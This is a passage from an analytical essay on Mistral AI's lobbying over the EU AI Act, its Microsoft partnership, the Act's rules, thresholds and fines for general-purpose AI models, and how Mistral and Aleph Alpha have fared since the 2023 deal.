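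The most direct evidence of influence in France is a boast by Stanislas Polu, founder of the start-up Dust. After a dinner at the Élysée Palace to which Macron had invited Dust and Mistral, Polu wrote on Twitter that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. Unlike a list of meetings, this is a participant's own account of cause and effect. But it comes from Dust, not Mistral, and the quoted words don't identify the announcement, so it shows that Macron was receptive to start-up founders but not who changed the French position on the Act.

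Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". They may well have, since their meetings came at the right time and the French and German governments adopted their argument. But both governments already wanted national AI companies to succeed, so some of the persuasion may have been unnecessary.

Criticism also came from Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, who said during the last weeks of the talks that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest. Mistral denied that it was trying to block regulation, and in his November statement Mensch supported the Act's original purpose of making products safe. The denial is fair for the Act as a whole, but Breton's quarrel was about foundation models, and Mistral did oppose binding rules for those.

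### Microsoft's €15 million

On 26 February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the Act, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership. Microsoft invested €15 million and would host Mistral's models on its servers and offer them to customers. The investment was only a seventh the size of Mistral's first funding round, but the partnership was awkward for a company that had asked for lighter rules in the name of European independence.

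Some people began to suspect that Mistral had been lobbying for American companies all along. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the negotiations had noticed Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, to examine whether Mistral had broken lobbying transparency rules by acting as a front for Microsoft.

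The timing gives the suspicion some support. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quoted Microsoft's president as saying that the investment talks had taken "some months of work". Those months, counted back from February, could easily include the final weeks of the negotiations in December, but the phrase is too vague to show that the talks had begun before the three governments' revolt on 9 November.

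Microsoft's own lobbying fits the theory less well. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft asked for the Act to cover only "the most capable category of models". That would have exempted Mistral for the time being and imposed duties on OpenAI, Microsoft's most important partner. Mistral opposed any binding rules on models, so if it was speaking for Microsoft, it was asking for more than Microsoft had asked for in writing. Google, which resisted the tiers, was closer to Mistral's position.

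A company can take a moderate position in public and still be glad when another takes a tougher one. Mistral and the American companies shared an interest in weaker rules, which would explain their behaviour without any secret arrangement. Mistral also had American ties well before February, because Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was one of its major investors.

The Commission said it would look at the partnership under EU competition rules. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, because it had not given Microsoft material influence over Mistral. That decision was about control of the company, so it could not settle the Green members' question of whose interests Mistral had represented in Brussels.

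### Proper lobbying and sound arguments

Whether the lobbying was proper depends on whom O contacted in the French government, on whose behalf he did so, and whether Mistral disclosed the interests it represented. A list of O's contacts with the economy ministry in 2023 would help answer this more than meeting totals would.

Those facts don't affect what it costs to test and document a model, or how strong the case against tiers is. O's interests matter mainly where readers had to take the argument on trust. The open letter gave no figures for its predictions, so readers had to rely on the signatories' judgement. They had good reason to want to know that one of the letter's organisers owned part of Mistral.

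## The rules that were adopted, and how European developers have fared

The December 2023 deal kept binding duties for every developer but reserved the heaviest duties for an upper tier. The European Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the governments approved it in May. The rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's name for what the negotiators had called foundation models, have applied since 2 August 2025.

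### The compromise

The basic duties stand in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of that article. Every provider must:

- document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and show this to the AI Office on request;
- give downstream companies enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
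- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, a small burden that Mistral escapes.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and let anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits all of this. It released Large 4, its biggest model, in October 2026 under its own licence, so whether Large 4 qualifies for the exemption depends on what that licence allows.

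None of this relief applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's upper tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. One criterion is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a number kept from the Spanish presidency's November draft.

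artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers in the upper tier to evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and tampering.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | One list for all developers | One model card for all developers | Basic duties for all, extra duties for models with systemic risk |
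| Documentation | Extensive, with no open-source exemption | The public model card | Technical files and information for downstream companies, with open-source relief |
| Finding and reducing risks | Everyone | No general duty | Only models with systemic risk |
| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |

The Parliament got duties in the law itself, fines and a central enforcer. The three governments lost on all of these points and on their opposition to tiered rules. But they got much of what they wanted for models below the threshold, because a small developer has no general duty to test for risks and reduce them, run a quality management system or register its model. The duty to save energy was reduced to a duty to document how much the model consumed.

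The governments did worse on the threshold. The November draft had set it at 10^26 FLOP, but the final law set it at 10^25, which mattered a great deal to Mistral.

### Which Mistral models pass the threshold

A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six FLOP for each active parameter and each token of training data. A token is a word or part of a word. Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token, and many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters but only 52 billion active ones, so it would reach the threshold at about 32 trillion tokens:

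6 × 52 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP

That is a lot of text but not an unusual amount. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Large 4 could easily be over the threshold, but outsiders can't calculate this because Mistral doesn't disclose its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

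The research group Epoch AI has estimated the computation behind two older models by other means. It puts Mistral Large, released in February 2024, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the cost of training and a cloud company's prices for chips, and Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, at 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch labels both estimates low-precision, and the first is so close to the threshold that a small error could put the model below it. The second is further above the threshold. Large 2 uses all of its 123 billion parameters for every token, so it would have passed the threshold at under 14 trillion training tokens.

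If the estimates are right, Mistral reached the upper tier less than three months after the December deal set the tier's threshold, but would have stayed below the November draft's threshold for years. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had expected the upper tier to hold three companies, all American.

Mistral has not described its newer models this way. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page in the company's legal documentation, classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. That label may be correct, because Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters and would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can then argue that the model's capabilities don't justify the classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European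 Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The threshold may also change. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would help Mistral more than OpenAI or Google, whose largest models would probably stay above it.

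### A fine that weighs more on small firms

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

| Annual turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
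|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |

These are maximum fines. The Commission has to keep a fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. Still, the champions argument has a point here, because an investor in a young company has to think about the worst case.

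The EU did not fix this when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two limits for most other breaches, and extends part of that relief to a new class of "small mid-caps", but only for fines under Article 99, which deals with AI systems. For models, the limit under Article 101 is still "whichever is higher". A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks a fine of up to €300,000 if it breaks the rules for high-risk systems, and up to €15 million if it breaks the rules for models.

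Mistral would not have qualified for the relief anyway, because it has more than 1,000 employees. The limit for a small mid-cap is 750 employees, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments.

### From the pause letter to enforcement

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties on models took effect, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, for models as well as high-risk systems. The companies included Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause the next day.

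Mistral's signature is hard to reconcile with Mensch's statement in March that the rules were workable. One explanation is that the Code of Practice, which was supposed to tell providers how to comply, had been due at the start of May and still hadn't appeared when Mistral signed.

The Code came out on 10 July, with chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers and one on safety and security for those whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to convince the Commission that it complies by other means. The Code helps providers meet their legal duties, whereas the three governments had wanted codes of conduct to replace such duties in 2023.

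By the beginning of August, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both signed the whole Code, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The American company Meta was the best-known to refuse, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Neither European champion treated the Code as a threat to its existence, though their signing doesn't show that it is easy to follow, since refusing has drawbacks too.

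The companies behind the July letter got half of what they asked for. The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in already regulated products to 2 August 2028. Orrick names missing technical standards as one cause of the delay. The amendments did not change the duties on models, the threshold or the fines.

This is close to the opposite of what the champions argument recommended. In 2023 Mensch and the three governments wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. At the end of 2026 the EU can enforce its duties on models, while most of its rules for high-risk uses are still a year or more away. Another amendment may help Mistral. The AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, so a product such as Mistral's chatbot has one supervisor for those rules instead of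 a different one in each country.

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and ask for access to source code. Downstream companies can file complaints against a provider, which partly addresses small firms' worry about depending on a developer's good faith.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

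Providers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission. These include Mistral Large and Large 2, the two models that Epoch places above the threshold.

### Mistral since the deal

In their open letter of June 2023, the executives predicted that innovative companies would leave Europe and investors would withdraw. Mistral stayed in Paris and raised money at a pace few European companies have matched. It announced €385 million on 10 December 2023, two days after the negotiators reached their deal, and raised another €600 million in June 2024. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in the company. A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the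 Technology Frontier* (2026) describes this as the largest equity round by any European technology company.

Samsung led that round, so the funding for Mistral, Europe's champion, is not all European. Microsoft also agreed in July 2026 to use part of Mistral's new computing capacity in Europe, a much bigger deal than its €15 million investment in 2024.

Money has not closed Mistral's gap with the leaders. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* reports that the model, released in May 2025, ranked 25th of the 115 models tracked at the time on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It tied with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which puts Mistral at least six months behind. It also scored a point higher than models that Meta and Alibaba had released the month before, so Mistral was keeping up with some far richer companies.

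In late 2026 the strongest models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest downloadable ones come from China. Mensch has not blamed the Act for the gap, and in March 2025 he said that Europe had bigger problems than regulation. A policy programme on Mistral AI's website lists complex regulation among Europe's obstacles, though, along with talent, investment and infrastructure. Mensch's foreword to the programme is mostly about dependence on foreign technology.

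### Aleph Alpha's retreat

Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with OpenAI, though it kept training some models. It turned to software that helps firms and public authorities use AI, including models made by others. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment.

He gave a commercial reason, and the timing supports this. The duties on models would not apply for another eleven months, and Aleph Alpha's models were far below the size threshold. Its funding was also weaker than it had looked, because much of the $500 million announced in November 2023 turned out to be research money and promised orders rather than equity it could spend freely on computing power.

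Andrulis had his own reasons to talk about the market rather than, for example, the quality of his models. But if the Act had been a main cause, he would have had good reason to say so, since his company had spent 2023 warning ministers about it.

### Two readings of the record

One reading is that the compromise saved Mistral. The company made its name in the autumn of 2023 by releasing good open models quickly, the second ten weeks after the first. The testing and documentation on the Parliament's list could have delayed each model by months. Mistral might then have had much less to show investors that December. It would also have faced vague legal duties when it had the least money for lawyers.

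The other reading is that capital, computing power and demand decided the outcome. Mistral has released about 40 models since 2023. The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost €0.8 million for a model of 10^24 FLOP. Even if every model had cost that much, the total would have been about €33 million, while Mistral has raised more than €5 billion. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had opposite results under the same law, so the law can't explain the difference between them. Demand for European suppliers also helped, as did industrial policy. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission had helped to set up, co-led the 2026 round.

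The second reading has more evidence behind it, but it mostly explains why one company outgrew the other under light rules. It can't show what heavy rules would have done, and they might have stopped both companies. No developer ever had to comply with the Parliament's list, either in the EU or in a similar market. Investors who backed Mistral in December 2023 already knew the list would not be adopted.

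The adopted rules are hardly a better test of the argument so far. The Commission could not fine anyone under them for their first year, and the models most likely to have put Mistral in the systemic-risk tier are exempt until August 2027. If the AI Office decides that Mistral's Large 4 carries systemic risk, that would provide the first real measure of what the heavier duties cost a European developer, although Mistral is now worth €21 billion.
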